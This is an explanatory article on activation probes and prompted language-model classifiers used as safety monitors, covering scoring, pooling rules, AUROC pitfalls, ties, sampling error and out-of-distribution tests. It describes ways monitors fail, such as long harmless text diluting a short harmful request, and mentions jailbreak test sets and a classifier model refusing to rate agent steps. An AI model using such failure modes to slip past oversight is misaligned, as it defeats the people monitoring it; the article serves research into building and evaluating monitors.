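# Activation probes and prompted language-model classifiers as safety monitors, and what AUROC does and does not show

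## What do activation probes and prompted classifiers read, and how do they give a score?

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system, scores each conversation or action, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Companies that serve large language models use monitors to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Researchers are developing others to catch a model that lies to its user or sabotages its task. After an alarm, the system may block the reply, run a check that uses more compute, or send the case to a human reviewer.

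An activation probe, or probe, is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. A prompted classifier is a language model that is given the text and instructions to judge it. Probes are a white-box method because they need access to the monitored model's internals, while prompted classifiers are black-box because they need only the text and actions.

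### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back to them, so each token's vector is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a prediction of the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for the running total. Layers use the stream to pass information to later layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced features that some layers write into small parts of the stream and later layers read.

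A probe can work because a token's vector carries information about more than the token itself. Halfway through the model's layers, the vector also carries information about the preceding words, and often about the topic and purpose of the text.

The numbers in these vectors are the activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a 1,000-token conversation produces about 655 million activations in the residual stream alone.

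### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Suppose a tester has 1,200 conversations with known labels and a monitor that raises an alarm at any score above 0.9. The counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 120/200 or 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 10/1,000 or 1%. Together, these rates are the monitor's operating point at that threshold. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.5, the monitor might flag 170 harmful and 80 harmless conversations, which moves the operating point to a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 8%. AUROC, the usual summary score, covers all thresholds. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,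 and an AUROC of 1 means the monitor separates harmful from harmless conversations perfectly.

Someone has to choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept for each case caught, because the data alone don't determine it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chose the threshold for monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The company minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

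### Training a linear probe

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) note in *Telling FIBS* that the most studied kind of probe is the linear probe, a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer.

The builder first collects texts and labels each one y = 1 for harmful or y = 0 for harmless. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, for a probe that detects requests about biological weapons. The builder then runs every text through the monitored model and saves the activations at a single layer, usually near the middle. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues built probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. They compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B on held-out training data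 and chose layer 31 of 80.

For the moment, let each text supply one vector x, say the one at its last token. Training looks for a list of weights w, as long as x, and a single number b, such that

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out close to 1 for harmful texts and close to 0 for harmless ones. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b to make the total of

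−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as it can over all training texts. This penalty, the cross-entropy, is close to zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one.

A probe with 8,192 weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by chance, so builders often add a penalty on large weights. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, fitted their probes with a routine from a Python library and found that a strong penalty worked best on raw activations.

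After training, w and b stay fixed. The monitored model processes each new text, and the probe applies the same formula to the resulting activations. For example, a toy model might have three activations instead of 8,192, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and x = (1.5, 0.5, 1). The sum is then 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88. This score raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

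The score is safer to use as a ranking than as a probability. A score of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance of harm, because half the training texts were harmful, a share very different from that in real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues also found their own probes' scores imperfectly calibrated. Geometrically, w is one direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and the score measures how far along that direction a text lies. Some builders replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures.

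### Pooling: from many tokens to one score

A real text has hundreds or thousands of tokens, each with its own activation vector h_t. Pooling is the rule that turns them into one score. Before the sigmoid, the score for token t is s_t = w·h_t + b. For example, a message of T = 1,000 tokens might contain a dangerous request that takes up ten tokens in the middle, with those ten scoring +5 each and the other 990 scoring −1 each.

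**Mean pooling** averages over all tokens: s = (s_1 + … + s_T) / T. Here that gives −0.94, or 0.28 after the sigmoid, so the message looks harmless. Mean pooling suits harm that runs through a whole text, but it tends to miss a short harmful request inside a long one, where Cunningham and colleagues describe the signal as drowned by noise.

**Last-token pooling** keeps only the final score, s = s_T, which is −1 in the example. Information flows forwards through the text in these models, so only the last vector can draw on everything before it. But the model computes that vector to predict the next token, and the probe can't use anything the model hasn't carried forward to that position. McKenzie and colleagues found this rule consistently poor, while Tillman and Mossing got much better results from the last token than from an average of length-normalised activations. They used different models,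 texts and labels, so neither ranking seems likely to hold in general. Appending a question about the text can also make the last token more useful to the probe.

**Maximum pooling** uses the highest token score: s = max(s_1, …, s_T). In the example, this gives +5, or 0.99, which easily catches the request. The rule tends to miss harm that builds up across a text without any one token scoring high. It is also prone to false alarms, because a single stray high score can trigger one, and longer texts have more chances of containing such a score. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, maximum pooling nearly matched the best probes on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because single words in those dialogues reveal the stakes.

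**Attention pooling** learns which tokens to weigh. It has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

s = a_1(v·h_1) + … + a_T(v·h_T) + b, where a_t = e^(q·h_t) / (e^(q·h_1) + … + e^(q·h_T)).

The weights a_t add up to 1. Suppose v gives the same token scores as before, and q·h_t is 4 for the dangerous tokens and 0 for the rest. The ten dangerous tokens receive 36% of the weight, and the score is +1.13, or 0.76 after the sigmoid. If harmless text is added until the message is ten times as long, the score drops to −0.69. On very long inputs, harmless text can therefore dilute the dangerous tokens under attention pooling, as it does under the mean.

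An attention probe can also give the most weight to the wrong words. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had the highest harm score, but the probe put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes" and rated the text low-stakes. Attention probes still performed best overall in their tests, though only slightly better than plain averaging.

### How a prompted classifier gives a score

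A prompted classifier needs no fitting. The builder writes an instruction that defines the harm and the form of the answer, and software inserts the text and runs the model. Tillman and Mossing, for instance, ask the model whether the passage contains violence and instruct it to answer "Yes" or "No". The model returns words, but the monitor needs a number, and there are three common ways to get one.

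The simplest way to get a score from a prompted classifier is to parse its verdict, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Kramár and colleagues do this with Google's Gemini models. Such a classifier has a single operating point and no threshold to adjust. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack requests and flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% and flagged 0.2%. A developer who wants a trade-off between these two has to reword the prompt, which may not produce it.

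A prompted classifier can give its score as a suspicion rating from 0 to 100. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' set-up, the classifier receives the user's task and the transcript of an AI agent's actions so far. It reasons freely and ends with a number inside a marked tag, which software extracts.

The scale is coarser than it looks. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 15,406 chatbot answers for quality. The models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their ratings were multiples of five. The researchers calculated that this was equivalent to a scale with 7 to 12 equally used levels. Ratings of harm also cluster, though the pattern may differ.

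Ties matter because a threshold can't separate cases that share a score. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the top score of 100 to so many harmless steps that, for two of the three agents it monitored, no threshold could keep the false positive rate at 1% and still flag anything. (A few of those top scores stood for requests that the provider had blocked.)

A prompted classifier can also refuse to give a score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined to rate 3,434 of 21,720 steps by one agent, including about half of the harmful steps. If a refusal counts as "no alarm", the classifier does no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead counted refusals as the highest suspicion, which is defensible but makes every refused harmless step a false alarm.

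McKenzie and colleagues avoided refusals by never letting the model write an answer. They composed two verdicts in advance, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and measured how likely the model found each as a continuation of the prompt. If the log-likelihoods are L_high and L_low, the score is a softmax over the two:

p = e^(L_high) / (e^(L_high) + e^(L_low)) = sigmoid(L_high − L_low).

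With L_high = −2 and L_low = −3.5, p is sigmoid(1.5), or 0.82. This score varies almost continuously, so ties become rare and the builder can set the threshold anywhere. Gondara and colleagues make the same point about token probabilities in general. The method requires access to those probabilities, and in McKenzie and colleagues' version the model cannot reason before giving its verdict.

A prompted classifier needs no training, but developers may still use labelled data to choose its prompt. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four prompt templates and, for each model, picked the one that did best on labelled examples. The choice mattered a good deal for the smaller models. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their prompt and saw no significant improvement.

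A fine-tuned classifier has features of both approaches. It is a language model whose weights have been trained further on labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final part of the model, which turns vectors into word predictions, with a linear classification head. The head resembles a linear probe, but training also changes all the layers beneath it. Like a prompted classifier, the fine-tuned model needs only the text as input.

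### What each kind of monitor requires

Most of the work in building a probe is labelling examples. People can't interpret raw activations, so they need labelled examples to find the right direction, whereas a prompted classifier can start from a written description. If the definition of harm changes, the owner of a prompted classifier edits a paragraph, but the owner of a probe has to relabel the examples and train the probe again. The relabelling takes longer than the training, which took McKenzie and colleagues at most two hours on one graphics processor using saved activations.

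Like probes, fine-tuned classifiers are usually trained on labelled cases without being given the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that traditional classifiers have to infer the policy from those cases. Gpt-oss-safeguard is an exception because, although it is fine-tuned for safety classification, it takes any written policy as part of its input.

Probing also requires access to the model's activations, so a company can probe a model it runs itself, but an outside auditor who can only send the model text and read its replies cannot.

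A probe is tied to one version of one model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, updated the models, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, had little effect: AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, it fell by that much in 43% of cases. The information was mostly still there but had moved to a different direction. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired the stale probe in all 111 cases by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which took no new labels. At least for models of this size, then, dependence on the model version is more a maintenance burden than a fatal flaw. A classifier that reads only text can be used with the new version unchanged.

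### Why a probe is nearly free, and when it is not

The monitored model already computes activations for every token of the conversation to answer the user, and a probe reuses them. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 8-billion-parameter model over the same text takes about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many, and running a second copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 billion.

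In practice, a monitor's cost is best judged relative to the cost of the model it monitors. Kramár and colleagues point out that a prompted classifier as capable as the monitored model could double the total cost. Smaller classifiers cost less but still add to the total. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's earlier separate classifiers required 23.7% extra compute, and that a newer two-stage system requires about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues give a figure of 0.1% for a simple probe, but it is only illustrative because they keep the details of the model confidential.

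The difference in compute between probes and prompted classifiers grows with the number of kinds of harm they check for. For each additional kind, a probe computes one more weighted sum, while a prompted classifier whose instructions come before the text must process the whole text again. Tillman and Mossing reduce this work by putting the question after the text, so that the model processes the text once and then only a short question for each kind of harm.

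A probe takes less computation than a prompted classifier of the same size only when the activations it reads are already available. A company reviewing last month's conversations won't have them unless it saved them, which takes about 16 kilobytes per token for one layer of Llama-3.3-70B at two bytes per number. The activations are also unavailable when the monitored model is closed and the probe has to read a different, open model. Someone then has to run the open model over the whole text, which takes as much computation as running a prompted classifier of the same size. A probe that reads an appended question needs extra computation for the added tokens, about 3% in Cunningham and colleagues' illustration.

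The estimates also leave out training, which requires few computing resources for short texts but can require many more for long ones. Kramár and colleagues found that training on prompts of up to a million tokens required 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

### Out-of-distribution data

Data are out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from the data used to build the monitor, whether in topic, length, language, format, or the way the harm appears. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes this as the situation a deployed monitor faces. The main reason is that real examples of harmful requests are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues assume that such requests are a negligible share of actual traffic. Collecting thousands of genuine bioweapons requests would take a long time,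 so they used Anthropic's Claude models to generate all 70,000 of their training prompts, both harmful and harmless. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write theirs.

Examples of deception by AI systems are even harder to collect, because models rarely deceive anyone unprompted. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, a collection they call largely artificial. Most of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with follow-up questions added. Much of the rest comes from deception games and from models instructed or pressured to lie.

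Users of a deployed system write text that was not generated to train the monitor, and attackers look for wording that its training data doesn't contain. Researchers approximate these conditions by testing monitors on data from sources not used in training. McKenzie and colleagues tested on six outside datasets, including medical records and posts about mental health. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and simple multi-turn conversations, then tested on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and on inputs close to a million tokens long. David and Fomin trained on 12 of their 13 datasets and tested on the remaining one.

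A prompted classifier has no training set for the task, so a text cannot differ from its training examples in quite the way it can for a probe. But its builder still uses a sample of texts to choose the prompt and threshold, and real traffic can differ from that sample.

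## What does AUROC measure?

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots a monitor's true positive rate (TPR) against its false positive rate (FPR) at every possible threshold, using a set of labelled test cases.

### From scores to a curve, and from the curve to pairs

Suppose a monitor gives three harmful cases the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless cases the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 1 it flags nothing, so the ROC curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the true and false positive rates are both zero. As the threshold drops past each score, the curve moves up by a third if the case is harmful and right by a quarter if it is harmless.

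| Threshold just below | Case now flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | harmful | 0% | 33% |
| 0.7 | harmless | 25% | 33% |
| 0.6 | harmful | 25% | 67% |
| 0.4 | harmful | 25% | 100% |
| 0.3 | harmless | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | harmless | 75% | 100% |
| 0.1 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

The area under these steps consists of two rectangles, one 1/4 wide and 1/3 high and the other 3/4 wide and 1 high. The total is 1/12 + 9/12 = 10/12, or about 0.83.

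The area also equals the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful case scores higher. This is because each harmless case adds one strip to the area, and the strip's height is the share of harmful cases that score above that harmless case. Here the harmful case scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs. The two exceptions pair the harmless case that scored 0.7 with the harmful cases that scored 0.6 and 0.4.

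If that harmless case had scored 0.6 instead of 0.7, the threshold would pass a harmful and a harmless case at the same moment, and the curve would move diagonally. The diagonal cuts a rectangle in half, so the tied pair counts as half a pair, and AUROC is 10.5/12, or 0.875. In general, if S+ is the score of a random harmful case and S− the score of a random harmless one,

AUROC = Pr(S+ > S−) + ½ Pr(S+ = S−).

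*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this definition for activation monitors. A value below 0.5 means the monitor tends to rank harmless cases above harmful ones. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can happen simply because someone set the software to treat lower scores as more suspicious.

### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold. This is useful because the threshold often depends on where people will use the classifier. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) give the example of a medical screening test that has to be evaluated before different clinics choose their own thresholds. Researchers likewise have to evaluate a new kind of probe before its users choose a threshold.

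The price is that AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, work out exactly what it averages. Suppose an operator reviews the most suspicious fraction m of all cases and catches some share of the harmful ones. Averaged over every m from 0 to 1, that share is

π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC,

where π is the base rate. With a base rate of 1% and an AUROC of 0.91, the average is 0.906. So when harm is rare, AUROC is very nearly the share of harm an operator would catch with a review budget picked at random, anywhere between nothing and everything. A budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%, though hardly anyone could afford to review 80% of a chatbot's traffic.

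AUROC also stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, so a probe has the same AUROC before and after the sigmoid. A change of scale can therefore make a threshold useless without changing AUROC. In the seven-case example, a threshold of 0.65 flags the cases at 0.9 and 0.7. If every score were halved, the same threshold would flag nothing, but AUROC would still be 0.83.

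AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, because each pair contains one harmful and one harmless case however common each kind is. If the tester replaced each harmless case in the example with 100 copies, the ROC curve would not change, but the operator would see a larger share of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.35, the original test set produces four alarms, three of them correct. The enlarged one produces 103 alarms, with the same three correct.

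Finally, AUROC lets us compare methods that use different score scales. It treats a probability from a probe, a suspicion rating out of 100 and a difference of log-likelihoods all as orderings of the same cases. The comparison is straightforward if one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere. He and colleagues warn that when the curves cross, each monitor is better over part of the range, so we can't choose between them by comparing areas. They cite two heart-rhythm measures that both had an AUROC of 0.74, though one was better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones.

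Gulati and Wunder found something similar when comparing a probe with a prompted classifier. They had the language model Qwen2.5 7B solve school maths problems and then judge its own answers. The classifier's score was the probability the model gave to "yes, this is correct", while the probe used the model's activations from the same pass. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But when each method flagged the 5% of answers it rated most likely to be wrong, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the classifier 31%.

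Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, would drop AUROC for the MCC, which is computed from the counts of true and false positives and negatives and so requires a threshold. Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, defend AUROC as one measure among several. Their position seems better for research on new monitors, because the operating threshold isn't known yet. Once an operator has set a limit on false alarms, the TPR at that limit measures the monitor's performance more directly than AUROC does.

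### Yes-or-no verdicts

A prompted classifier that answers only yes or no causes a particular problem when researchers compare it with a probe. Standard software joins its single operating point to the bottom left and top right corners with straight lines. The area underneath is

AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) proves this by counting pairs of one harmful and one harmless case. A classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% flags only the harmful case in 78.4% of pairs. It gives both cases the same verdict in another 21.2%, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.784 + 0.106 = 0.89.

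In Muschelli's example, giving ties half credit instead of none raises a binary test's AUROC from 0.364 to 0.604. Most software counts ties as half, but for the same data, one command in the statistics package Stata returned 0.604 and another returned 0.364.

Muschelli also objects that the straight lines suggest operating points that the classifier doesn't offer. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, defend the lines by pointing out that an operator could reach any point on them by randomising. But randomising would be an odd way to run a safety monitor. To lower the FPR from 2% to 1%, an operator would have to ignore half the alarms at random, and would then catch 40% of the harm instead of 80%.

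Now compare this classifier with a probe whose AUROC is 0.91. Suppose the probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same variance, and that the two means are d standard deviations apart. Gneiting and Vogel give formulas which in this case reduce to

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and TPR = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(FPR)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to d = 1.90. At an FPR of 2%, Φ⁻¹(0.02) is −2.05, so the TPR is Φ(−0.16), or about 44%.

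The probe has the higher AUROC but catches little more than half as many harmful cases at the same false positive rate. To catch 80% of them, it would have to flag about 15% of harmless cases. Its extra area comes from the right-hand part of the plot, where its curve runs above the classifier's straight line. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 2% cannot use that part. Gneiting and Vogel suggest calling any AUROC between 0.85 and 0.95 "strong", which covers both monitors.

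The gap can be even wider for a real classifier. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on short prompts had a TPR of 91.4% and an FPR of 0.3%, which gives an AUROC of 0.956. A probe with normally distributed scores and the same AUROC would have a TPR of about 37% at that FPR.

The mismatch can also favour the probe. Converting the 0.91 probe to yes-or-no answers with a threshold at 2% FPR would lower its AUROC to 0.71, although the probe and its activations would be the same. The most favourable threshold would give only 0.83. A researcher who compares a probe's continuous scores with a classifier's verdicts may therefore find that the probe has an advantage of 0.1 or 0.2 that comes entirely from the answer format. It is fairer to set the probe's threshold so that its FPR matches the classifier's, and then compare the two TPRs. Muschelli similarly recommends comparing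 the binary test with the continuous one at its best threshold.

### Coarse ratings and ties

A suspicion rating from 0 to 100 is less coarse than a yes-or-no verdict, but if the model uses only ten of the values, only nine thresholds give points between the corners of the ROC curve, and straight lines connect the points.

The number of ties depends on the model and the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Llama 70B rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5. It rated the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. Counting each tie as half correct would give a score of 71%. When a model rated the same answer ten times, at least a fifth of its ratings differed from its most common one.

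Tied scores are usually less of a problem for AUROC than for the operating points. Suppose a prompted classifier gives the top rating of 100 to 90% of harmful cases and 3% of harmless ones. Its AUROC is about 0.935 even if it ranks the remaining cases no better than chance. But any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 3%, because all the cases rated 100 are flagged together. Software that interpolates linearly between points on the ROC curve will still report a true positive rate of 30% at a 1% false positive rate. GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings had this problem for two of the agents it monitored.

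Scores built from token probabilities mostly avoid this problem. The probes and prompted classifiers that McKenzie and colleagues compare both produce nearly continuous scores, so neither gains an advantage from its score format. Gulati and Wunder used the probability of "yes" rather than the verdict for the same reason.

Token probabilities can also refine a numerical rating. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary ratings tied in 27% of comparisons between attempts at command-line tasks. To reduce ties, it averages all the ratings on the scale, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model puts 60% on a rating of 15 and 40% on 16, the score is 15.4 instead of 15. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 20 rating tokens instead of one raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repeated ratings raised it from 74.7%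 to 77.4% but required more computation. These modest improvements suggest that most of the classifier's mistakes came from misjudging the attempts rather than from rounding the ratings.

### Sampling error

An AUROC computed on a test set is an estimate, and it can be inaccurate when the test set is small. In the seven-case example, AUROC would have been 1 instead of 0.83 if the tester had happened not to collect the harmless case that scored 0.7.

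*Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) sets out a formula for the variance that the statistician Donald Bamber published in 1975. For large test sets it comes down to

variance ≈ V+/N+ + V−/N−,

where N+ and N− are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases. V+ describes how much harmful cases differ from one another in the share of harmless cases they outscore, and V− is the equivalent for harmless cases.

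The formula matters for safety monitors because harmful examples are scarce. For the normal-score probe with an AUROC of 0.91, a test set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless cases gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.06. Raising the number of harmless cases to 5,000 narrows the interval only to ±0.04, and narrowing it further requires more harmful cases rather than more harmless ones.

Published intervals can be even wider. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used 135 families of physics questions to test a monitor that reads a model's hidden states. The monitor's AUROC was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.82. A baseline that used no activations scored 0.70, well inside that interval.

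Overlapping intervals don't prove that two monitors are equally good, since both were tested on the same cases and a hard case may lower both scores. Gulati and Wunder therefore estimate the difference directly. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, compute both AUROCs on it and subtract. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For the Qwen model above, the probe's AUROC minus the classifier's was −0.015, with an interval from −0.048 to +0.017, so the data don't show which ranked better. For Gemma 3 12B on the same problems, the difference was +0.030, with an interval from +0.001 to +0.063. That test had 1,319 answers, but only about 80 were wrong. He et al. recommend the DeLong test, a standard formula for the same purpose.

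An interval can also leave out important variation. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe three times, and their error bars show how much the result varies between those runs. The error bars leave out variation from the choice of test cases, even though one of the six test sets has only 86 cases. Rows from the same task also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Gao accounts for this by resampling whole tasks or requests instead of individual rows.

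### Which harmless cases?

A larger test set reduces sampling error but can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of cases. AUROC depends on the kind of harmless cases in the test set, not their number. If the tester adds ten requests for recipes to the seven-case example and the monitor scores each of them 0.05, the number of pairs rises from 12 to 42, of which 40 are in the right order. AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.95, even though the monitor is no better at telling the harmful cases from the harmless one that scored 0.7.

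When a test set mixes easy and hard harmless cases, its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs on the two kinds, weighted by their shares. A monitor might score 0.99 against everyday requests and 0.70 against hard negatives, which are harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.96 if the test set has nine everyday requests for every hard negative and 0.85 if it has equal numbers of each, so two papers could report these different figures for the same monitor.

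McKenzie and colleagues wrote some hard negatives by hand. In one, someone had gone out through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked whether that was very wrong. Their probe rated the message high-stakes, but changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency". The probe would have a lower AUROC on a test set full of such messages than on one without any.

The same researchers had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation in their main test sets from 1 to 10, and removed those rated 4 to 7 because the right label was unclear. This is a reasonable way to get reliable labels, but it also removes the conversations that a monitor is most likely to misrank. The AUROCs are therefore probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, which includes these ambiguous conversations.

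## Which monitor holds up better on unfamiliar user requests?

On requests unlike those used to build the monitors, the best prompted classifiers have usually done somewhat better than the best probes, but a good probe can beat a prompted classifier that runs on a small model. The evidence comes mainly from McKenzie and colleagues, who compared AUROC on six outside datasets, and Kramár and colleagues, who fixed a threshold for each monitor and counted its errors on nine kinds of input.

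### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as those where a user asks for medical or investment advice, using about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, a few words were enough to tell the two apart. So they had it invent pairs of situations on the same topic, then write one message for each situation in the same tone and language and at a similar length.

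In one pair, an anxious writer asks how to gather evidence against a chemical plant that is illegally dumping waste, and another anxious writer asks how to revive students' interest in a composting project. A probe can't separate these two by topic or tone. Word choice still helped distinguish the training texts, since a classifier that only counted words got 88.9% of them right.

The six test datasets look quite different. They contain conversations about harmful requests, tasks in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. The training texts average 99 tokens, while the test datasets' averages range from 23 to 804.

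The researchers compared their probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two kinds of text-only monitor: models with 1 to 12 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the same synthetic texts, and models with 1 to 70 billion parameters that they prompted.

On synthetic texts held back from training, the probes had an AUROC above 0.99. On the six outside datasets, the attention probe averaged 0.916. In other words, it went from misranking fewer than 1% of pairs to misranking about 8%. The prompted models had these averages on the same six datasets:

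| Prompted model | Verdict only | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.970 | 0.928 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.908 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.766 | 0.544 |

The probe easily beat the 1B models, did about as well as the 8B and 12B models when they gave only a verdict, and lost to the two largest. Reasoning before the verdict helped Gemma 3 12B a lot but made Llama 3.3 70B worse. The smallest models often failed to give a usable answer when they had to reason first, with Llama 3.2 1B failing 77% of the time.

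These figures are uncertain because the researchers report lower averages elsewhere in the paper for two of the prompted models, 0.929 for Llama 70B and 0.877 for Llama 8B. With the lower averages, Llama 70B still beats the probe, but by 0.01 instead of 0.05, and Llama 8B falls clearly behind the probe instead of tying with it.

The results for fine-tuned models are also mixed. After fine-tuning, Llama 8B did better than the probe, but the larger Gemma 12B did worse. The researchers suspect that they hadn't found good training settings for Gemma. Changing one setting lowered its AUROC on the tool-use dataset from about 0.9 to below 0.7.

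At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe catches 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model, prompted Llama 70B, catches 55%. Prompted Llama 8B also catches more than the probes at this rate, although its AUROC is lower than the probes' in the researchers' main comparison. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes and most of the language models could not work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They see the probe as a first filter that passes cases to a stronger monitor, and think a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable in that role.

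The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The probes beat every text-only monitor except prompted Llama 70B on the prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but lost to nearly all of them on the mental health posts. The researchers don't know why, but they describe some of the probes' mistakes, including false alarms on short remarks with no context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on long posts describing depression alongside ways of coping with it.

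In the tool-use dataset, the probes tended to miss high-stakes cases. A request for a stock price sounds routine, but the stakes are high if the model is supplying a trading firm with live data. To classify such cases correctly, a monitor has to know what the system is for, and the conversation may not contain that information.

### Adding a few real examples

Probes improve quickly when trained on some labelled examples from the setting where they will be used. McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on the synthetic texts, trained it further on a small sample, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, from an outside dataset, and tested it on other conversations from that dataset. They could do this for four of the six datasets, because the other two had no examples set aside for development.

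In a shorter account of the work on LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 real examples to the probes' synthetic training texts raised their mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it rose above 0.97, higher than for any text-only monitor, including prompted Llama 70B. Probes trained only on the real examples did worse, especially when there were few of them, and were still slightly worse with 256.

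This helps anyone who can label a few hundred conversations from their own service. It helps less when harm is rare, because half of the 256 examples have to be positive. A company could probably find 128 conversations about serious medical questions in a day's traffic, but finding 128 genuine requests for help with a biological weapon would be much harder.

The result also doesn't show that probes learn more from real examples than language models do. The researchers didn't train the fine-tuned models on the same examples, which they acknowledge as a gap in their work. For the prompted models, they used the development data only to choose among four prompt templates. A developer with 256 labelled conversations could also put some of them in the prompt, or rewrite the instructions after reading the mistakes. A fair test would give every monitor the same examples.

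### Who decides what counts as high-stakes?

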